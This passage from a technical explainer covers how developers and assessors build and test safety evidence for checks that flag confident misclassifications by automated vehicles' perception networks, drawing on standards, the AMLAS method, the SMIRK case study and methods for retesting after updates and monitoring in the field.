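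The test still doesn't check which label the vehicle gave the object. A parking system may drive at no more than 30 km/h. A car with the Uber test car's braking limits could stop from that speed in about 10 m, compared with 102 m from 120 km/h. A check that is slow or raises many false alarms might therefore be acceptable in a car park but useless on a motorway.

### Self-certification in the United States

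US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, so NHTSA does not approve a vehicle type before sale. It can investigate problems afterwards and order a recall. Manufacturers of automated driving systems must also report certain incidents, and in 2026 NHTSA sought to renew a streamlined version of this requirement for three years. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. A US developer doesn't need an authority's agreement before using a generative or closest-match check, but may have to defend that choice after a crash.

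### What the ISO and UL standards ask

Regulation 2022/1426 requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by faults, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. This requirement does not oblige manufacturers to follow either document. ISO replaced ISO/PAS 21448 with a full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022, two months before the Commission adopted the regulation, and the 2026 amendment did not update the reference.

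**ISO 21448** (2022) separates known scenarios from unknown ones, and hazardous scenarios from harmless ones. An overturned trailer is a known hazard once an engineer has listed it, while an object nobody has thought of may be an unknown hazard. The developer has to reduce the risk from both kinds to an acceptable level, using targeted tests for known hazards and broader exploration, such as long test drives, for unknown ones. A check for confident misclassification could help reduce this risk. Its alarms might also lead engineers to hazards missing from their list, but not to those involving objects it wrongly accepted.

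**ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, developers have to specify, verify and maintain datasets, much as they do software. This matters for the perception network, and also for a check's stored examples and the pretraining data of its feature extractor. The document also covers safety measures during operation, which would include a check.

**ISO/TS 5083** (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system. At that level, the developer also has to consider when a check raises an alarm and what hazards the vehicle's response could create.

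**UL 4600** (third edition, 2023) is a standard for safety cases. Koopman, whose argument about heavy tails appears above, led its development. It lists topics that a safety case should address, including machine learning and its training data, but does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for performance. It also calls for indicators that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true after deployment. For example, a developer who claims that a check misses at most 1% of confident misclassifications would need a way to notice when the real figure is higher.

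Developers can use these standards to organise their safety argument and find gaps in it. They still have to show that their chosen check works in the vehicle, because general provisions on monitoring do not make any particular check acceptable.

### Driving systems that produce no class labels

Some newer driving systems, called end-to-end systems, use a single network to turn sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands. If such a system outputs no list of objects, there is no "pedestrian" label for a check to reject, although the system may still treat a moose like a pedestrian.

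In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN drafting group identify the issues these systems raise, discuss possible requirements, and then amend the rules if necessary. Its concerns included how hard it is to see how the network reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of a crash.

Japan later collected responses from governments and industry. According to GlobalAutoRegs, respondents broadly agreed that Regulation No. 185 already applies to end-to-end systems and that these systems should not be a special case. They also considered it important to explain a system's behaviour and trace the causes of its failures, and discussed topics including unknown scenarios, training data and retraining. Japan now proposes to move to the second step, which could lead to changes in the regulation or only in the guidance.

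A check on an end-to-end system would need something other than a label to examine. These are possible designs, not regulatory requirements:

| Available information | Possible comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data or the network's internal features | The closest scene from normal driving, stored or generated | An unfamiliar scene may not make the path wrong |
| Planned path | Solid surfaces that lidar or radar detects | A clear path now may not be clear when the moose moves |
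| Planned path and stored drives | Paths that vehicles safely took in the most similar scenes | Two scenes may look alike but require different paths |
| Predicted future images, if the system produces them | The images that the camera records moments later | The error may become visible too late to brake |
| An object list from an additional output | The same generative or closest-match comparison as before | The planned path may not depend on that list |

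Comparing the path with lidar data could detect the overturned trailer, but a moose standing beside the road doesn't block the path. The danger from the moose depends on how the system expects it to move, which the path may not show in time.

When the network outputs only a path, a miss also has to be redefined as a dangerous path that the check accepts, whatever the network's reason for choosing it. This definition is closer to what matters for safety, but it makes failures harder to explain. After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace the software's wrong path predictions to its changing labels. With an end-to-end system, they might not be able to tell whether it had mistaken an object for something else or recognised it and chosen a bad path. A record of the closest stored scene would help to explain the check's decision, but not necessarily the driving network's.

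The Netherlands has proposed a different addition to the rules, an "AI management system", which it presented to a UN group in October 2026. Manufacturers would have to follow set processes for data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. The system would work alongside the existing safety management system and apply to any type of AI. One stated aim is to avoid both AI tests for individual products and new approvals each time a manufacturer updates a model.

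That would make updates easier, but it could be a problem for a check, which developers have to retest whenever they retrain the driving network. An auditor who examines only the process can confirm that developers ran the test, but would need to see the results to know whether the check still works.

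## Assembling the evidence and judging it

The approval rules require a reasoned case for the whole vehicle, but they contain no template for a check on its perception network. The argument below is inferred from the rules' general wording, and an authority could ask for something different.

### A worked argument for one check

The example is a closest-match check with its own feature extractor, in a driverless car that uses motorways at up to 120 km/h. The main claim is that confident misclassifications of unusual objects create no unreasonable risk in those conditions. Six narrower claims support it, and the 90% target is invented:

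| Claim | Evidence | Likely objection | Result that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification covers the dangerous errors | A list of objects, wrong labels and deadlines, based on hazard analysis and incident reports | The list contains only what somebody thought of | Test drives keep producing dangerous errors that match nothing on the list |
| The check catches at least 90% of these errors | Approaches to kinds of object that played no part in development, with a fixed threshold | The objects were easier than real ones, or were in the extractor's pretraining data | The upper limit on the miss rate exceeds 10%, or the check repeatedly misses one dangerous kind of object |
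| Its failures are not tied to the network's | Joint counts of both failures by light, distance and confidence, and a list of shared parts and data | Both use the same camera | The check misses far more of the objects that the network confidently mislabels than of other unusual objects |
| False alarms create no unreasonable risk | Long recordings of ordinary driving, and track tests with a car following behind | Some rare but valid vehicles trigger an alarm every time | An ordinary kind of vehicle repeatedly makes the car brake hard |
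| The response finishes in time | Timings on the car's own computer under full load, and braking tests | Averages hide the slowest frames | The check raises an alarm, but the car brakes too late to stop |
| Performance holds after deployment | Repeated tests for each software version, and human review of labels that the check accepted | A miss raises no alarm | A release skips the repeated tests, or field data put the miss rate above 10% |

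The developer should fill in the last column before testing. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away a bad result, for instance by calling a missed object unrealistic. With 300 confidently mislabelled objects, the 90% claim would allow at most 21 misses, because a 22nd would push the upper limit on the miss rate above 10%.

The second and fourth claims have to hold at the same threshold. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate, so rates measured at different thresholds don't describe the same check.

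The third claim is needed because the average miss rate depends on the mix of test conditions. If developers measure misses on objects that the network really does mislabel with confidence, the average already includes any dependence between the network's failures and the check's. But if both fail mostly at night, a car that drives mainly at night will have more misses than expected from that average.

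A developer can sometimes save a failed claim by narrowing it. If the check works by day but not at night, the developer could remove night driving from the operational design domain (ODD). Leaving the night tests out of the evidence while the car still drives at night would not fix the failure.

### How AMLAS organises the evidence

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for producing evidence like this during development. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer it as guidance only. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a later version. Both have six stages, and each stage ends with a written argument. The last column applies the stages to the example check:

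| Stage | What the developer does | Example for the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out from the vehicle's hazards what the component must do | No wrong label may let the car keep its speed towards an obstacle |
| 2. Requirements | Turns this into something measurable | The check catches 90% of confident misclassifications |
| 3. Data | Collects separate data for development, internal tests and verification | The stored examples cover the vehicles on the route |
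| 4. Learning | Trains the component, records each decision and runs internal tests | A log explains the choice of extractor, number of neighbours and threshold |
| 5. Verification | Has the component tested on new data, independently of development | Testers use kinds of object that the developers have not seen |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the component in the vehicle and plans how to monitor it | Engineers measure timing on the car's computer and review field data |

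The arguments are usually drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. A claim at the top branches into narrower claims until each rests on a piece of evidence, and side notes record assumptions and context.

Verification data need not resemble everyday driving. Paterson and colleagues want testers to collect them with an "adversarial mindset" and to include more of the difficult but realistic cases. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the miss rate on objects chosen for their difficulty does not estimate the miss rate on the road, so a developer who needs both figures needs two sets of data.

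AMLAS covers one component, so the developer still has to fit the result into a safety case for the whole vehicle. It also focuses on supervised learning, in which people label the training data, so it suits a perception network better than a check whose feature extractor learned from unlabelled images, as DINOv2 did.

### SMIRK, a published safety case with a check

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a driver-assistance system with a simple generative check. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, where it makes emergency stops for pedestrians on a straight country road by day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. The team published the software, the data and all 34 documents that AMLAS called for.

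SMIRK works in four steps:

1. Radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds.
2. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder compresses the contents of the box by about 97% and reconstructs them. The check rejects the detection if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004.
4. A few rules test whether the detection is physically plausible, for instance that the pedestrian isn't flying. If it passes, the car brakes at full power.

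The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image, but the background hid the differences between pedestrians and other objects. Even with the cropped box, the check was unreliable at close range, so it ignores objects less than 10 m away. Once the check has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object.

The data contained eight human figures and five geometric shapes. Three of the figures and the cylinder went into development, two figures with the sphere and the cone into internal tests, and the rest into verification, which a different company led. These are the results within 80 m:

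| | Detector alone | Detector with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests: false detections | 444 | 13 |
| Internal tests: images with a missed pedestrian | 173 | 193 |
| Verification: false detections | 330 | 23 |
| Verification: images with a missed pedestrian | 210 | 2,972 |

The check rejected every geometric shape. The remaining false detections were real pedestrians with badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would have been right.

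The check added 20 missed images in the internal tests and 2,762 in verification. About 92% of those added in verification showed an adult man, and the only adult man in the verification data is a construction worker. The check wrongly rejected this rare but valid figure in almost 4% of its images, probably because nobody in the development data looked similar.

All the added misses were within 50 m. Four seconds before impact, SMIRK starts assessing whether to brake. At that point the person is 78 m away at 70 km/h but only 44 m away at 40 km/h, so the misses matter most at lower speeds or when somebody steps out late. The check never reconsiders a rejection, so one bad image can also cause SMIRK to miss a person for the rest of the approach.

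Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but whether it met one of them depends on which limit applies. The written requirement was that SMIRK should miss the pedestrian in at most one image in 99% of five-image sequences. When reporting the results, they used a limit of 97% instead. The detector alone reached 99.9%, and adding the check lowered this to 97.7%, which meets the 97% limit but not the 99% limit. The log of known errors covers children, partly hidden pedestrians and the check's trouble at close range, but not the construction worker.

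Tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem either. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, four of them with the construction worker, SMIRK braked every time without delay. It still hit two pedestrians who started 15 to 20 m from the car. In 13 encounters with geometric shapes, it never braked.

A rejection in SMIRK means the car doesn't brake and leaves the decision to the driver. In the overturned-trailer specification, a rejected object stays in the planner's list as an obstacle. A driverless car could not copy SMIRK's response, because it would have no driver to brake for the construction worker.

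The larger limitations come from the simulator. The unusual objects were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, with no animals or lost cargo. Apart from moving clouds, the scenery hardly changed, so the tests provide little information about false alarms on real roads. All the pedestrians had one radar signature, and all the shapes had another. One AMLAS claim is that the test platform represents the one on which the system will operate. This is easy to support for SMIRK, which operates in the same simulator, but could be one of the hardest claims to support for a real car.

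*Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Wang, 2025) has the same gap in its evidence. This master's thesis, written with Volvo Cars, tests a check based on feature distance in the CARLA simulator and leaves testing in real driving to future work.

### Scoring claims and evidence

A neat diagram of a safety argument can hide weak evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that Goal Structuring Notation, which is used to draw such diagrams, gives limited guidance on judging whether the evidence is good enough.

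In April 2026 the engineering society SAE published *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026), which proposes giving each claim in a safety case two scores. Procedural support measures whether the developer has specified a process, and implementation support measures whether the developer has shown that it followed the process. A separate score covers the status of each piece of evidence.

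If a developer claims to retest its check after every retraining, a written procedure would count as procedural support, but implementation support would require test records. An assessor might also give those records a lower score for status if they belong to an older software version. For SMIRK, separate scores could show that the process for independent verification was sound but ended with a different limit from the one in the requirement.

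The paper by Schnelle and colleagues, from the robotaxi developer Waymo, is meant mainly for the company's internal decisions and describes the method as "not conclusive on its own". In *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Wagner (2026) calls systematic ways of evaluating these safety cases "underdeveloped" and proposes a three-stage method, which Wagner has tried on cases from several developers. An authority therefore has proposals to draw on but no settled scoring system.

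### How an assessor could probe the check

The tests in this part are suggestions based on the weaknesses described so far, and no authority has prescribed them as a set.

The developer first gives the assessor a frozen version of the software, including the threshold and stored examples used by the check for confident mislabeling. The assessor then runs the network without the check on recordings of many unusual objects withheld from the developer. Only the objects that the network confidently mislabels can be used to test the check. If the network confidently mislabels 5% of unusual objects, 200 of them yield about ten test cases. The assessor can stage some of those on a track.

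Ten objects can expose a bad check but cannot confirm a good one. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on safety arguments, discusses measures that are positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for counterevidence. One measure with these properties compares how likely the evidence $e$ is if a claim $c$ is true and if it is false:

$$\log_{10}\frac{P(e \mid c)}{P(e \mid \neg c)}$$

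If the true miss rate is 10%, the check has a 35% probability of catching all ten objects. If the miss rate is 50%, the probability is 0.1%. The measure, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, is about 2.6, so catching all ten is strong evidence for 10% over 50%. But the probability is 60% for a miss rate of 5%, so the measure is only 0.2 when comparing 5% with 10%. The developer will know the objects after the test, so the next assessment needs new ones.

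The assessor can inspect the stored examples that most closely match each missed object, then delete them and run the check again. If the check still accepts the object, removing a few bad examples won't fix the problem, and the extractor is the more likely cause.

**One sensor removed, and the check switched off.** These two tests work best together. In this invented example, a car approaches overturned trailers 20 times in each setting:

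| | Lidar on | Lidar off |
|---|---|---|
| Check on | Stops in time 20 times | Stops in time 14 times |
| Check off | Stops in time 19 times | Stops in time 3 times |

The check adds one successful stop with lidar, which could be chance, and 11 without lidar. The developer could present the check as a backup for lidar but couldn't credit it with all 20 successful stops. If the car treats a missing sensor as a fault and refuses to drive, the assessor can remove the lidar data from recorded drives instead, though a recording cannot show how the car would have responded.

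The assessor should also compare how often the car brakes hard or responds too late in ordinary traffic with the check on and with it off. In SMIRK's case, comparing results with and without the check revealed the missed pedestrians.

The assessor can repeat the same approaches with the same objects at night, then compare the suspicion scores pair by pair. A trailer whose score drops from well above the threshold to just above it still passes, but with almost no margin. The trailer specification covers only dry roads. Unless the developer has extended it to rain, the assessor would use rain to test whether the car recognises that it has left the specified conditions.

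### What to repeat after an update

*Assurance 2.0* raises the question of how relevant evidence about a previous version is. This question applies to every software update, and a small change to the network can matter a great deal for a check.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10, saved 21 versions of each, and tested three checks on every version. As in their earlier experiment with OpenMax, detection tended to improve with accuracy. But among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by as much as 10% on photographs of other objects and 20% on house numbers. Nothing in the training results indicated which versions would do better.

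Henriksson and colleagues suggest that each change to the network's weights may require a new search for the check's settings. However, results also varied for one of the checks that used plain softmax confidence, which has no such settings, so retuning alone may not be enough.

The images were small, and the versions included different types of network, so the figures may overstate the effect of retraining a single network. The checks also used the networks' output scores, and only one check, OpenMax, relied on stored statistics from the training data.

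Retraining can make a threshold on distances to stored features unsafe, as the earlier example of traffic signs and an overturned trailer shows. The trailer's distance to the nearest stored sign was 3.2 and the ordinary sign's was 1.0, so a threshold of 2 separated them. If retraining halves every feature and doubles the weights the network then applies to them, every label and confidence stays the same. But after the developer rebuilds the store, the trailer's distance is only 1.6, and a check with the old threshold accepts it.

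Scaling all vectors to length one would prevent this error, but not one caused by retraining that changes their directions. If the developer also keeps the old store, the check compares new vectors with old ones, and the distances between them may be meaningless.

A check with a separate extractor avoids both problems, but retraining can still change which objects the network mislabels. Suppose the old network confidently mislabelled 50 test objects and the check caught 45. If the new network confidently mislabels only ten, including the five that the check missed, the check's miss rate rises from 10% to 50%. The check still misses five objects, so the car is no less safe on the test objects, but the claim that the check catches 90% of errors is now false.

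The table suggests what to repeat after common changes:

| Change | What to rebuild or reset | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a network whose features the check uses | Store and threshold | Misses, false alarms and joint failures |
| Retraining a network when the check has its own extractor | Nothing, unless false alarms change | Misses, false alarms and joint failures |
| New extractor or generator | Stored examples if it has any, and threshold | All tests, including timing |
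| New stored examples | Threshold, if false alarms change | False alarms, and misses on unusual objects that resemble the new examples |
| New camera or image processing | Store and threshold, with new recordings | All tests |
| New on-board computer or number format | Threshold, if scores change | Timing, and scores on a fixed set of images |
| New planner | The confidence above which a wrong label counts as dangerous | Misses, response time and the effects of false alarms |
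| Larger ODD | Store and threshold | All tests in the new conditions |

The number format matters because developers often convert a network to less precise numbers so that it runs faster in a vehicle. In their traffic-sign detector example, Paterson and colleagues rerun the verification tests on the final hardware after such a conversion. They also repeat the whole deployment stage of AMLAS whenever a component changes.

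A fixed set of test objects lets developers compare software versions, but they will gradually tune the software to it, so they also need a second set that they replace regularly. They could also agree with the authority in advance which changes need only an internal retest and which results the authority wants to see before release. Whether an update requires a new approval would still depend on the rules that apply to the vehicle.

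### Finding misses in the field

A log of alarms contains no misses, so the developer has to search among labels that the check accepted. Several kinds of record can help:

| Record | What might reveal a miss | What it would overlook |
|---|---|---|
| The object's label over time | A "traffic sign" at 120 m becomes a "truck" at 40 m | Objects that keep the wrong label |
| The object's motion | A "pedestrian" moves at 40 km/h | Stationary objects |
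| Lidar or radar data | Something solid stands where the label is "road" | Wrong labels for objects that the network located correctly |
| Crashes, late braking and reports from people | The car responded badly to an object | Misses that happened to do no harm |
| A random sample of accepted labels | A person sees that the label is wrong | Few misses by design, but most rare ones by chance |

For each object, the log should include the label, confidence, suspicion score, closest match and software version. A car cannot keep all its sensor data, but it could save a few seconds of recordings when one of these signs appears and at random moments. Developers can then analyse the recordings overnight with methods that are too slow for braking, such as a diffusion model that needs 18 seconds per image.

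Only the random sample gives a direct estimate of how common misses are. Because they are rare, developers could review more of the labels that the check almost rejected, then correct for this. If reviewers examine accepted label $i$ with probability $q_i$, the estimated number of misses is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{q_i}$$

where the sum covers the misses that they found. Suppose a fleet records ten million accepted labels, of which 100,000 were close to the threshold. Reviewers examine 10% of those and find 12 misses. They also examine 0.1% of the other 9.9 million and find one. The estimate is 12/0.1 + 1/0.001, or 1,120 misses, and 1,000 of them come from the single miss in the second group. That makes the estimate very uncertain, but reviewing only the borderline labels would have hidden most of the problem.

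An assessor can also compare two independent searches to estimate how many misses both overlooked. Borg and colleagues used this technique, called capture-recapture, on the faults that reviewers found in SMIRK's specification. If a search for changing labels finds 40 misses and a search for conflicts with lidar finds 30, with 12 on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. The searches found 58 different misses between them, so about 42 remain undiscovered. If both searches mostly find the same obvious cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

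Paterson and colleagues list monitoring as an open question because nobody has settled how to confirm that requirements and test evidence remain valid throughout a system's life. They also describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that, in use, classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included this hazard, so the developers had to revise it. A miss on the road could require the same response. If the specification doesn't list that kind of error, the developer has to return to the first claim in the argument, because adding one more stored example won't be enough.
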